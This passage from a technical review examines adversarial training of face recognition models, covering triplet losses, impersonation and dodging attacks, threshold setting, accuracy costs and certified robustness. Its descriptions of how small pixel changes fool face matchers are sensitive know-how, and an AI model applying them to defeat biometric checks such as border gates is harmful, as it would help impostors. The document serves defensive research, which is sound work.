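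Most triplets have zero loss and zero gradient, so neither training nor an attack on this loss has a direction to follow. For example, let β = 0.2 and let the anchor and positive be 53° apart, a distance of 0.89. A negative 90° from the anchor is at a distance of 1.41, so the loss is max(0, 0.2 + 0.89 − 1.41) = 0. A negative at 60° is at a distance of 1.00, which gives a loss of 0.09 and a usable gradient. A negative this close to the anchor is called hard.

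In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) train ordinary classifiers with a triplet loss added to the cross-entropy. For each triplet, they use the nearest negative in the current batch, because searching the whole training set would take too much computation and extremely hard negatives can slow convergence. They generate the altered images by attacking the cross-entropy alone. On CIFAR-10, using the nearest negative gave 50.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD with 20 restarts, compared with 45.6% for a random negative. On MNIST, the choice made almost no difference.

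Any of the three images in a triplet can be perturbed. The anchor appears in both distances, so perturbing it can imitate either attack, while the positive appears only in the first distance and the negative only in the second. Mao and colleagues perturb the anchor, arguing that an altered image tends to be near the boundary between classes and gives more useful gradients when it belongs to both pairs. Swapping the anchor and positive lowered their CIFAR-10 result by less than one point, so this choice mattered less than the choice of negative. *Person Re-identification with Adversarial Triplet Embedding* (2020), which concerns recognising the same pedestrian in different images, also perturbs the anchor to create harder triplets. *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the anchor of face triplets and then chooses the hardest negative.

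Panum and colleagues perturb the positive example. This leaves the distances to negatives unchanged, which helps because metric training can become unstable when those distances get too small. However, it also means that training doesn't directly include impersonation attacks.

Zhou and colleagues found that a direct adaptation of PGD training to ranking made their networks collapse, which they attribute to excessively hard examples. The triplet loss can reward such a collapse. If every image has the same embedding, both distances are zero and the loss is β, or 0.2 in this example, whatever the attacker does. Now suppose that attacks on a working network regularly push the positive out to 90° and bring the negative in to 53°. The loss is then 0.2 + 1.41 − 0.89 = 0.72, so the network can lower its loss by giving every image the same embedding.

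Their remedy, the anti-collapse triplet, leaves the anchor unaltered and perturbs the other two images to bring them together:

min over δp, δn in S of ‖f(p + δp) − f(n + δn)‖

After the attack, training uses the ordinary triplet loss to separate the positive and negative again. When the attack succeeds completely, the positive and negative are equally far from the anchor, so the loss is exactly the margin β. The attack stops there, and collapsing the embeddings would not lower the loss.

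### Margin-based triplet embedding regularization

Zhong and Deng designed a triplet method specifically with face recognition in mind. It adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss, which in their face experiments is ArcFace. At the start of each epoch, the method randomly assigns half of the training people to be sources and the other half to be targets. It then pairs photographs from the two groups and attacks each source photograph x_s to make it resemble its target x_t:

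δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖∞ < ε that minimizes ‖f(x_s + δ) − f(x_t)‖²

This is an impersonation attack on embeddings. It takes repeated steps of one brightness level, although Zhong and Deng also describe a version with a single large step. The network then pays the penalty

R = max(0, m + ‖f(x_s + δ*) − f(x_s)‖² − ‖f(x_s + δ*) − f(x_t)‖²)

averaged over the batch. The altered photograph is the anchor, its own original is the positive, and the target is the negative. To avoid the penalty, the altered photograph has to be closer to its original than to the target, by a margin of m in squared distance. This m is separate from the angular margin in ArcFace.

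The margin m determines how much rotation goes unpenalized. If the source and target are 90° apart and the attack rotates the source by ρ directly towards the target, the penalty is zero when cos ρ − sin ρ ≥ m/2. Zhong and Deng used a different margin for each of three training sets.

| Training set | Margin m | Largest turn without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 0.2 | 41° |
| VGGFace2 | 1.2 | 20° |
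| MS1M | 1.4 | 15° |

At ArcFace-IR's threshold, rotating an embedding by 16° is enough to impersonate a stranger whose embedding is 90° away. Only the margin of 1.4 would penalize every successful impersonation of this kind. With a margin of 0.2, an attacker could succeed without any penalty. These angles describe only the objective. The trained networks may rotate embeddings more, because the penalty competes with the classification loss, or less, because training does not stop exactly where the penalty ends.

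A larger margin can also reduce accuracy. On MNIST, Zhong and Deng found that raising the margin made a small network, LeNet-5, more robust but slightly less accurate on unaltered digits, while the larger ResNet-18 barely changed. They recommend a larger margin for small networks.

The method trains the model more thoroughly against impersonation than against dodging. Every attack moves an embedding towards another person in the training set, so the attacks may not explore directions that lead away from the attacker's own face without approaching anyone else's. The attack that moves an embedding away from its original position searches those directions too.

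### From training people to new people

For a border gate, robustness on the people in the training set is valuable only if it extends to travellers outside that set. Inferring that it does relies on several premises, some more secure than others.

One assumption is that the training attack rotates the embedding nearly as far as possible. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack, but only for the cross-entropy loss of ten-class networks, not for distances between embeddings.

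A low training loss must also imply a small rotation. This holds by construction for a direct penalty on displacement. For margin-based triplet embedding regularization, it depends on the margin, and for a classifier's loss it can fail, as the two photographs 80° apart show. Panum and colleagues offer some evidence that training on pairs reduces displacement. They trained networks to map two artificial classes into a two-dimensional embedding space, and the adversarially trained network's embeddings shifted much less under attack. However, both classes were in the training data.

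The rotation also has to stay small on new photographs of the people in the training set. It may not, since Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 image classifier had about half the robust accuracy on test images that it had on training images of the same classes.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness for people outside the training set. It checks sensitivity only around the training photographs, and nothing in its objective limits the network's sensitivity around a face unlike any of them. New faces could still benefit because the same network processes every face, so they would gain if training lowered its sensitivity to small pixel changes everywhere. Panum and colleagues express a similar intuition in terms of the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the movement of an embedding and the change in the image that causes it. A sufficiently low constant over all faces would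 guarantee that a small change to any face image rotates its embedding only slightly.

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether sensitivity falls for new classes. Panum and colleagues trained on half of the classes in three datasets and tested on the other half. They counted how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, with and without a five-step PGD attack with a budget of about 2.6 brightness levels.

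| Dataset | Training classes | Ordinary training: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 100 | 59.1% / 3.9% | 58.2% / 20.3% |
| Car models | 98 | 74.0% / 1.4% | 72.1% / 35.7% |
| Products sold online | about 11,300 | 71.8% / 0.7% | 66.7% / 53.6% |

Robustness carried over to unseen classes in all three cases, but to very different degrees. The network trained on products kept most of its accuracy under attack, while the one trained on birds lost about two thirds. Product training sets, like those for faces, cover thousands of classes. This might help the network generalize, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate that cause. The attack also used only five PGD steps, which makes it a fairly weak test. Zhong and Deng provide more direct evidence from faces. Their method reduced impersonations by people from Labeled Faces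 in the Wild (LFW), most of whom did not appear in training.

The last premise is that the embeddings of new people remain well separated. Even a small rotation can change match decisions if many pairs start close to the threshold. Zhou and colleagues also tested on unseen bird species, where the nearest unaltered picture showed the right species 53.9% of the time after ordinary training. This fell to 27.5% with the anti-collapse triplet and to 8.5% when they trained on images displaced in arbitrary directions. A network's embeddings can thus become harder to move even as the network gets worse at telling new classes apart.

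The inference is plausible, and the experiments with unseen classes support it, but optimising a min-max objective over the people in the training set does not prove it. Evaluators have to attack photographs of people who were not in the training set, and also report how well the model recognises those people without an attack.

### Setting the threshold again

Adversarial training changes the distances between the embeddings of ordinary photographs, as well as the effect of attacks, so a distance threshold that worked before the training may be wrong afterwards.

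Suppose training halves every angle in the earlier example. The angle between the same-person pair falls from 53° to 27°, the angle between the strangers from 90° to 45°, and the largest turn an attacker can cause from 20° to 10°. Under the old threshold of 74°, the system would accept the two strangers without any attack. Dodging would look impossible, since a 10° turn only brings the same-person pair to 37°. With a new threshold of 36°, halfway between the pairs, an attacker can defeat either decision with a turn of a little over 9°. Before training, the attacker needed about 18° and could cause 20°, so the system is no more robust even though the embedding moves half as far.

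The size of a rotation therefore matters only relative to the gap between the angles of same-person and different-person pairs. No threshold can protect both kinds of pair against a rotation larger than half that gap. The threshold's position within the gap determines how much rotation the system can withstand from dodging and how much from impersonation.

Thresholds already vary widely among ordinarily trained models. On LFW, Yang and colleagues calculated optimal thresholds between 1.083 and 1.683 for their fifteen models (angles of 63° and 81°). Two models with the same architecture and form of margin loss had thresholds of 1.083 and 1.552. Using one model's threshold for another would therefore make any comparison of their robustness unreliable.

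Zhong and Deng instead set the threshold as an operator would, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. LFW's standard test contains only 3,000 pairs of different people, so that rate permits three false matches, and the threshold depends on the few most similar pairs. If adversarial training changes the similarity of one of those pairs, it also changes the threshold and the measured success of every attack.

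## What face models gain and lose against small pixel changes

An attacker can usually fool an ordinary face model by changing each pixel value by less than two brightness levels out of 255. Yang and colleagues found this in RobFR when they tested fifteen ordinary models and six adversarially trained ones on the 6,000 standard pairs of LFW, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. For each pair, they altered one photograph and searched for the smallest per-pixel change that made the model misjudge the pair.

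The basic iterative method (BIM) in these tests is PGD without the random start. It uses the model's parameters to take 20 steps along the gradient of the distance between the two embeddings. Across the fifteen ordinary models, the median smallest ℓ∞ change needed to fool a model was between 1.06 and 1.78 levels for dodging and between 0.77 and 1.41 for impersonation. Larger networks were slightly harder to fool. The dodging median was 1.59 for a ResNet-50 and 1.28 for ShuffleNetV1, a network small enough to run on a phone.

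Impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on fourteen of the fifteen models, although Yang and colleagues describe it as generally harder. RobFR's lax thresholds probably explain this. ArcFace-IR's threshold is about 74°, so two strangers whose face embeddings are 90° apart are only 16° from a match.

Attacks also succeeded without access to the target model's parameters. Yang and colleagues computed pixel changes using their own models while covering random squares around facial landmarks, so that the attack did not depend on a single region of the face. The changes fooled Microsoft's commercial service in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts.

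### Before and after PGD training

The table compares ordinary IResNet50 models with PGD-trained models that use the same loss. The last four columns give the median smallest change under BIM.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, dodging | ℓ∞, impersonation | ℓ2, dodging | ℓ2, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.7% → 87.7% | 1.72 → 9.89 | 1.25 → 11.42 | 0.86 → 2.16 | 0.64 → 2.61 |
| CosFace | 99.7% → 86.2% | 1.78 → 9.83 | 1.09 → 10.02 | 0.91 → 2.30 | 0.56 → 2.37 |
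| SphereFace | 99.6% → 88.9% | 1.50 → 9.88 | 1.25 → 12.69 | 0.77 → 1.72 | 0.66 → 2.34 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% → 85.0% | 1.41 → 9.88 | 0.92 → 10.64 | 0.77 → 2.31 | 0.50 → 2.64 |

After training, an attacker limited by the ℓ∞ norm needs a change five to seven times as large as before for dodging, and nine to twelve times as large for impersonation. The median changes also exceed the training budget of 8 levels. Two other models, one trained with a general form of PGD training and the other with TRADES, had similar medians of 10.2 to 10.6 levels. They also had the highest clean accuracy of the six models, at 91.3% and 91.0%.

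The gain is smaller for the ℓ2 norm, which the training did not use. RobFR divides this norm by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. A shift of 8 levels everywhere therefore counts as 8 in either norm. On this scale, the required change grew only two to three times for dodging and three and a half to five times for impersonation.

PGD training lowers the accuracy of an ArcFace model from 99.7% to 87.7%. The ordinary model misjudges 18 of the 6,000 test pairs, while the PGD-trained one misjudges about 740. This drop is more serious than the same drop on CIFAR-10, because guessing gives 50% accuracy on this test but only 10% on CIFAR-10.

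RobFR specifies neither the ordinary models' training data nor the architecture of the adversarially trained models, so it does not establish on its own that adversarial training caused the whole gap. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarially trained ArcFace and CosFace models from the RobFR library and gives their architecture as IResNet50, the same as in the ordinary models above. All of the adversarially trained models learned from CASIA-WebFace, which has about 490,000 photographs. That is small by current standards, but Zhong and Deng reached 99.5% on LFW with an ordinary ArcFace model trained on the same collection, using a modified ResNet-50. The training data can therefore explain only a few tenths of a point, and adversarial training causes nearly all of the gap.

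### How far to trust a median of ten levels

Two models with the same median can offer very different protection. Suppose that on one model every attack needs between 9 and 11 levels, so an attacker limited to 8 never succeeds. On another model, 45% of pairs need only 2 levels and the rest need 10. The median is again about 10, but the same attacker now succeeds on nearly half the pairs. The difference matters most when attackers can choose their victims, since an impersonator will look for an employee whose face is easy to impersonate. The PGD-trained ArcFace model misjudges about one pair in eight without any attack, so those pairs need no change.

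An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that would work, because a better search might find a smaller one. RobFR's estimates are more credible because its white-box attacks use the same distance that decides whether two faces match, and don't depend on class labels. The adversarially trained models also show no obvious sign of gradient masking. One-step FGSM needed a median change of 11.62 pixel levels to dodge the ArcFace model, while the iterative attack BIM needed 9.89, as expected if the gradient is a useful guide.

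Twenty steps without restarts is a modest test by present standards, though, and RobFR includes nothing like AutoAttack's combination of four attacks. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which had already withstood PGD, by three points. If face models behave similarly, a stronger attack would somewhat lower the medians of about ten levels but leave most of the gain.

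RobFR's other defences show that testing with a weak attack can overstate robustness. JPEG compression before recognition kept clean accuracy at 99.6% and appeared to raise the ℓ2 median for dodging to 1.36 under BIM. Under a stronger attack adapted from Carlini and Wagner's, the median was 0.75, within the range of the undefended models. Random resizing and padding kept clean accuracy at 99.4% and had a median of 1.86 under the stronger attack, the same as the PGD-trained ArcFace model. That median may also overstate robustness, because RobFR's white-box attacks don't average gradients, the step Athalye and colleagues used to break this defence completely on ImageNet.

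### The loss at a strict false match rate

Accuracy at LFW's best threshold understates the damage at a border gate. That threshold gives false matches and false rejections equal weight, so a model with 87.7% accuracy may accept about 12% of strangers. An operator who permits one false match in 1,000 must set a much higher similarity threshold, which will reject many genuine travellers.

In a simple model, the similarity scores of same-person and different-person pairs follow two normal distributions with equal spread. The accuracy at a threshold midway between their means then determines how far apart the distributions are, and therefore how many same-person pairs the system accepts at any false match rate.

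| False match rate | Accepted by a model with 99.5% accuracy | Accepted by a model with 87.7% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 65% | 0.7% |

Real scores don't follow normal distributions exactly, especially in the tails, but measurements on LFW confirm the size of the problem. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds of four adversarially trained models from the RobFR library to give a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

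| Model | Required cosine similarity | Largest accepted angle | Same-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 0.918 | 23° | 12.8% |
| PGD, CosFace loss | 0.484 | 61° | 28.5% |
| PGD, ArcFace loss | 0.590 | 54° | 38.9% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 0.768 | 40° | 51.9% |

The best of the four rejects nearly half of all genuine pairs. Deng and colleagues' ordinary ArcFace model, which had far more training data, accepted 95.6% of genuine pairs on the harder IJB-C test at one-tenth the false match rate.

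Kim and colleagues put the usual threshold for ordinary open-source models at a cosine of about 0.2. After TRADES training with the ArcFace loss, the most similar strangers in LFW have a cosine above 0.9, so the embeddings of different people have crowded together. This crowding may account for much of the model's apparent stability, as in the earlier example where training halved every angle.

LFW has only 3,000 different-person pairs, too few to test a false match rate of one in a million. If the normal model is even roughly right, the PGD-trained ArcFace model would be useless at that rate.

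### Differences between groups of people

Adversarial training made CIFAR-10 classifiers much worse at some classes than at others, so it could plausibly reduce face recognition accuracy more for some demographic groups than for others. Both RobFR and Zhong and Deng report only overall results, which don't show whether this happens.

A shared threshold makes such differences easy to miss. Suppose nine tenths of the different-person pairs come from one group, with a false match rate of 0.05%, and one tenth from another, with a rate of 0.55%. The overall rate is 0.1%, which meets the operator's target, but members of the second group are eleven times as likely to match a stranger. If adversarial training crowds one group's embeddings more than another's, it would widen this difference even when the operator resets the threshold. LFW is too small to detect the effect. Evaluators would need a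 larger test set to compare each group's two error rates at a shared threshold, before and after adversarial training.

### Fine-tuning costs much less accuracy

Zhong and Deng lost far less accuracy by fine-tuning an ordinary ArcFace model, usually for no more than three epochs. They compared their margin-based triplet embedding regularization with a simpler baseline that adds adversarial examples to the fine-tuning data.

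The tests covered only impersonation. Each of the 13,233 photographs in LFW was altered to match five chosen people in turn, for about 66,000 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a hit if the altered photograph came within a match threshold set at one false match in 1,000. The table gives the average hit rate under the iterative attack, and the accuracy on LFW and on YouTube Faces (YTF), a collection of videos.

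| Training set | Method | Hits, ε = 5 | Hits, ε = 10 | LFW | YTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| | Adversarial examples | 5.7% | 49.5% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| | Triplet regularization | 3.5% | 27.4% | 99.5% | 94.8% |
| VGGFace2 | Ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| | Adversarial examples | 5.5% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| | Triplet regularization | 6.1% | 35.6% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
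| MS1M | Ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| | Adversarial examples | 20.1% | 62.6% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| | Triplet regularization | 7.9% | 61.4% | 99.8% | 96.9% |

This comparison is better matched than RobFR's, because each group of three rows shares an architecture and a training set. The loss on LFW is at most 0.2 points, or twelve pairs. Ordinary models already score close to the maximum on LFW, so small losses hardly show there. YTF is more informative, and the loss there reaches 0.9 points. Even so, none of these models loses close to the 8 to 14 points that separate RobFR's adversarially trained models from the ordinary ones.

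Part of the explanation may be that the fine-tuned models are less robust. RobFR's impersonation medians of 10.0 to 12.7 levels mean that an attacker with a budget of 10 succeeds in at most about half of cases, which is similar to the hit rates here. But Zhong and Deng used a stricter threshold, which makes impersonation harder, and a weaker attack. Their attack had no random start and took steps of one level, six at ε = 5 and twelve at ε = 10, so a pixel had almost no steps to spare for changing direction. An attack with more steps and restarts would probably hit the fine-tuned models more often at RobFR's laxer thresholds.

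The training schedules differ as well. RobFR's objective uses only altered photographs, while Zhong and Deng's also includes the ordinary loss on unaltered ones, and their training starts from embeddings that already separate people well. A fair test would attack both kinds of model with the same strong attack, at the same false match rate. The small drop in accuracy after fine-tuning is encouraging, but without that test it is weaker evidence about robustness.

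Another result supports attacking embeddings instead of labels when testing a face model. Zhong and Deng also tested an attack that targets the label the training classifier assigned to the victim. At ε = 10, this attack succeeded in 0.1% of attempts against a model fine-tuned with adversarial examples on VGGFace2, while the attack on embeddings succeeded in 63.8%. Testing with only the label attack would have made the model look almost perfectly robust.

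### More data and newer tests

Larger training sets brought some of the largest gains on CIFAR-10, but the results for faces are mixed. MS1M has 3.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people, almost eight times as many photographs as CASIA-WebFace. With triplet regularization, the drop in accuracy on YTF shrank from 0.8 points on CASIA-WebFace to 0.2 on VGGFace2 and 0.1 on MS1M. The hit rate at ε = 10 rose from 27.4% on CASIA-WebFace to 35.6% on VGGFace2 and 61.4% on MS1M. Zhong and Deng also used a larger margin on the larger sets, so the table does not separate the effects of data and margin, but more data did not improve both accuracy and robustness.

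The best hit rate at ε = 10 was 19.5%. Zhong and Deng achieved it by fine-tuning the ordinary MS1M model with their method on VGGFace2, which has only 9,131 people but many varied photographs of each. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 99.5% on LFW and 96.8% on YTF. They recommend combining datasets this way for models trained on very many people.

STYLEAT, a recent method by Shapira and colleagues, also fine-tunes pre-trained face models. It processes each batch in three parallel branches. One preserves accuracy on unaltered photographs, another trains against changes to facial features, and the third adds a fast PGD attack with few steps.

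PGD training did much worse in a 2025 competition, described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On 11,000 same-person and 100,000 different-person pairs without any attack, the one entry that used PGD training had an equal error rate of 39.2%, compared with 4.1% for the winner and 50% for guessing. One impersonation attack raised the PGD-trained entry's rate only to 41.2%, but that entry could barely tell people apart even without an attack.

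This result is weak evidence about PGD training in general because it reflects one team's implementation. It also does not show that the winner's method is a better defence. The winning team blurred each photograph slightly before recognition, and the organisers built all the gradient-based attacks on a separate ArcFace model, without access to the entries. Blurring can disrupt noise prepared for another system, but an attacker who knows about the blur can include it when computing the gradient.

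Attacks can also weaken before they reach the network if they don't account for preprocessing. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) ran dodging attacks on an ordinary ArcFace model whose parameters the attacker knew, but varied the detector that crops the face. In the worst mismatch, between MediaPipe and OpenCV, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 22%. Many other combinations left it above 90%, and attacks optimised over several detectors and resizing methods transferred better, by up to 27%. RobFR applies its attacks to faces that are already cropped, so its figures apply to an attacker who knows the exact crop. They are a sound basis for comparing models but may overstate the danger to a complete system.

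### A face model with a certificate

All the results so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Kim and colleagues describe a face model by Paik and colleagues that comes with a proof of robustness. For a given pair of photographs, the proof gives a size below which no change can alter the model's decision, whichever attack is used.

A common way to get such a guarantee is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant. *LipSim* (2023) does this for a network that measures how similar two images look. If the constant is 1, a change to an image with an ℓ2 norm of r moves its embedding by at most r, so the distance to any other embedding also changes by at most r. The decision cannot change as long as r is smaller than the gap between the pair's distance and the threshold.

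For example, a network with a constant of 1 might use unit-length embeddings, pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and a cosine threshold of 0.231, the value Kim and colleagues used for Paik's model. That threshold corresponds to a distance of 1.24 between embeddings.

| Pair | Distance | Certified ℓ2 radius | Same radius as an even change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, cosine 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.45 levels |
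| Two strangers, cosine 0 | 1.41 | 0.17 | 0.23 levels |

A change of 8 levels to every value of a 112 by 112 crop has an ℓ2 norm of 6.1, about eighteen times the larger radius. This kind of certificate therefore covers a much smaller set of changes than PGD training aims at. These radii come from the illustration, not from Paik's model, whose radius Kim and colleagues do not give.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, explains that a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant can certify an answer with one ordinary forward pass. The argument about distances needs little more computation. Training the network is harder. Almost every standard network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but engineers need to know its value and make the resulting radius large enough to be useful. A small constant also limits how far the network can separate two similar-looking people.

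In Kim and colleagues' test, Paik's model accepted 84.0% of same-person pairs on LFW at a false match rate of one in 1,000, while the adversarially trained models accepted 12.8% to 51.9%. The comparison favours Paik's model, which was trained on a refined version of the much larger MS-Celeb-1M collection and has a different architecture with 22 layers. It still rejects about one genuine pair in six, a high error rate on a test where ordinary models make almost no errors.

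The certified model was also easier to impersonate with large pixel changes than the adversarially trained ones. Kim and colleagues used an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs over 20,000 iterations. It succeeded in 25.5% of attempts on Paik's certified model and in 1.6% to 3.7% on the adversarially trained models. They note that these changes were far larger than the usual budgets, so the result does not contradict the certificate, which applies only inside its radius. The adversarially trained models were harder to impersonate partly because they also rejected most genuine pairs. Generated faces fooled the certified model even more often, and no bound on pixel changes covers them.

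## Whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to another

PGD training makes a face model harder to fool with faint changes to pixel values, but a traveller at a border gate can change only what the camera photographs, for example by wearing glasses, and not the pixels themselves. The training might still help the gate more than it helps him, by the following argument. Let S be the perturbation set used in training, and T the set of changes the real attacker can make.

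1. The model resists every change in S.
2. T lies inside S, or resembles it enough for the features learned in training to help.
3. Therefore the model resists every change in T.

Engineers can test the first premise by attacking the model within S, but even the best CIFAR-10 model satisfies it for only about 75% of images. The second premise combines two very different claims. If T lies inside S, the conclusion follows logically, but if T only resembles S, the conclusion is a guess about what the network has learned.

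For a model trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, most physical changes lie outside S.

| Change to a face photograph | Largest change to a pixel value | Inside S? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 4 levels | 4 | Yes |
| Whole image 20 levels brighter | 20 | No |
| Sticker that changes the skin beneath it by 100 levels | 100 | No |
| Face shifted one pixel sideways, dark hair against a pale wall | about 200 | No |

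A budget that limits how much each pixel can change excludes large local changes, as well as smooth changes to the whole image that a person would hardly notice. A larger budget cannot fix this, because a sticker can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 levels, while a budget of 128 already lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, so that no model could do better than guessing.

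Robustness might still carry over if the new attack resembles those used in training. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, a network that has learned to ignore the faint texture should resist any attack that imitates it, including attacks outside S. Ignoring the texture doesn't help, however, when someone covers the stronger pattern with a sticker. Only experiments can show how often each case occurs, and the broadest ones use general image classifiers.

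### Training against several norms

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) examines whether one model can resist several kinds of change at once. One kind was limited by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. A low limit allows large changes to a few pixels but not small changes to all of them.

They proved that on some tasks no model can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. The proof uses the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. As before, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 makes the weak features indicate the wrong class but barely affects the strong one. An ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. The same budget spread over the weak features would move their average by only 0.0002.

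A +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack looks exactly like a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack. In both, the strong feature indicates class +1 and the weak features indicate class −1. Whichever class a classifier picks is right under one attack and wrong under the other, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%. Their average is 50%, no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker limit for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

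Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real photographs are less simple, so they also measured the conflict on CIFAR-10. Their ℓ∞ budget let each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 4 levels. Their ℓ1 budget was 2,000 levels in total, enough to turn almost eight values from black to white. Changing every value by 4 levels adds up to 12,288, more than the ℓ1 budget allows, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other. Union accuracy, in the last column, counts only the images that a network classifies correctly under both attacks.

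| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Against both, averaging the losses | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Against both, using the more damaging example | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carried over in both directions, but unevenly. Training against ℓ1 changes gave three quarters of the ℓ∞ robustness of direct training, while training against ℓ∞ changes gave only a quarter of the ℓ1 robustness of direct training. Training against both worked much better than one might expect from the theorem. Without any conflict, union accuracy could have reached 66.2%, the best result on the harder attack, so the conflict lowered it by about five points.

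ℓ∞ training did little against rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. When the attacker could choose between these and ℓ∞ noise, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 8.7% accuracy. A network trained against both kept 65.7%, but an attacker could reduce this to 56.0% by combining a smaller rotation and shift with weaker noise. Training against a list of attacks therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to mixtures of them, and the cost of training grows with the length of the list.

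On MNIST, ℓ∞ training gave no protection against ℓ1 changes. Under ℓ1 attacks, the ordinary network kept 12.4% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained network kept 12.1%, although the latter kept 91.1% under ℓ∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the ℓ∞-trained network's first layer, which had learned filters that respond only to pixel values above a threshold. One threshold was 0.3, the largest change to a pixel allowed in training. An ℓ∞ attack cannot raise a black background pixel past 0.3, so it never activates these filters, whereas an ℓ1 attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels and raise them well past the threshold.

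The filters also hide the gradient from attacks in other norms, because a black pixel below the threshold has no effect on their output. The ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget, but only 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. Networks trained against all three norms learned the same thresholds. The best of them had a union accuracy of 52.4%, although networks trained against a single norm kept at least 71.8% under the attack each had trained against. Photographs offer less opportunity for this shortcut because they have many intermediate shades, but the case shows that a network can become robust to S by learning something useless against changes outside S.

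### Attacks unlike those in training

Changes bounded by a norm are still a narrow family. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them against very different attacks. Their main score covers six: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, altered JPEG frequencies, fog, snow, and Gabor noise, a pattern that partly covers the picture. Each attack uses gradients to make its effect as misleading as possible. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes.

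The score compares a network's accuracy, summed over six strengths of an attack, with the best accuracy achieved by training directly against that attack. A score of 100 means the network resists the attack as well as one trained against it. The table shows the average score over the six attacks beside the score for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average of six other attacks |
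|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training with a small ℓ∞ budget tripled robustness to the other attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. Raising the budget from ε = 8 to ε = 16 levels made the network more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but shrank the gain against all the others, a loss that an evaluator who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would have missed.

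Training against ℓ2 changes carried over better. The budget of 2,400 in the table is enough to change every value by about 6 levels, but an attacker can concentrate it in part of the picture, so the network trains on more varied changes. ℓ2 training helped against every attack except fog. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to it doubled the computation and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

These scores somewhat overstate robustness, because each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class. In a 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and reported plain accuracy on the full ImageNet, with a main score that averages accuracy over eight of the attacks. The table shows three ResNet-50 networks. The training budget was 8 levels for ℓ∞ and 5 for ℓ2, where the ℓ2 budget assumes pixel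 values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Ordinary | ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG frequencies | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood-grain pattern | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Shifted colour bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Coarser pixels | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
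| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

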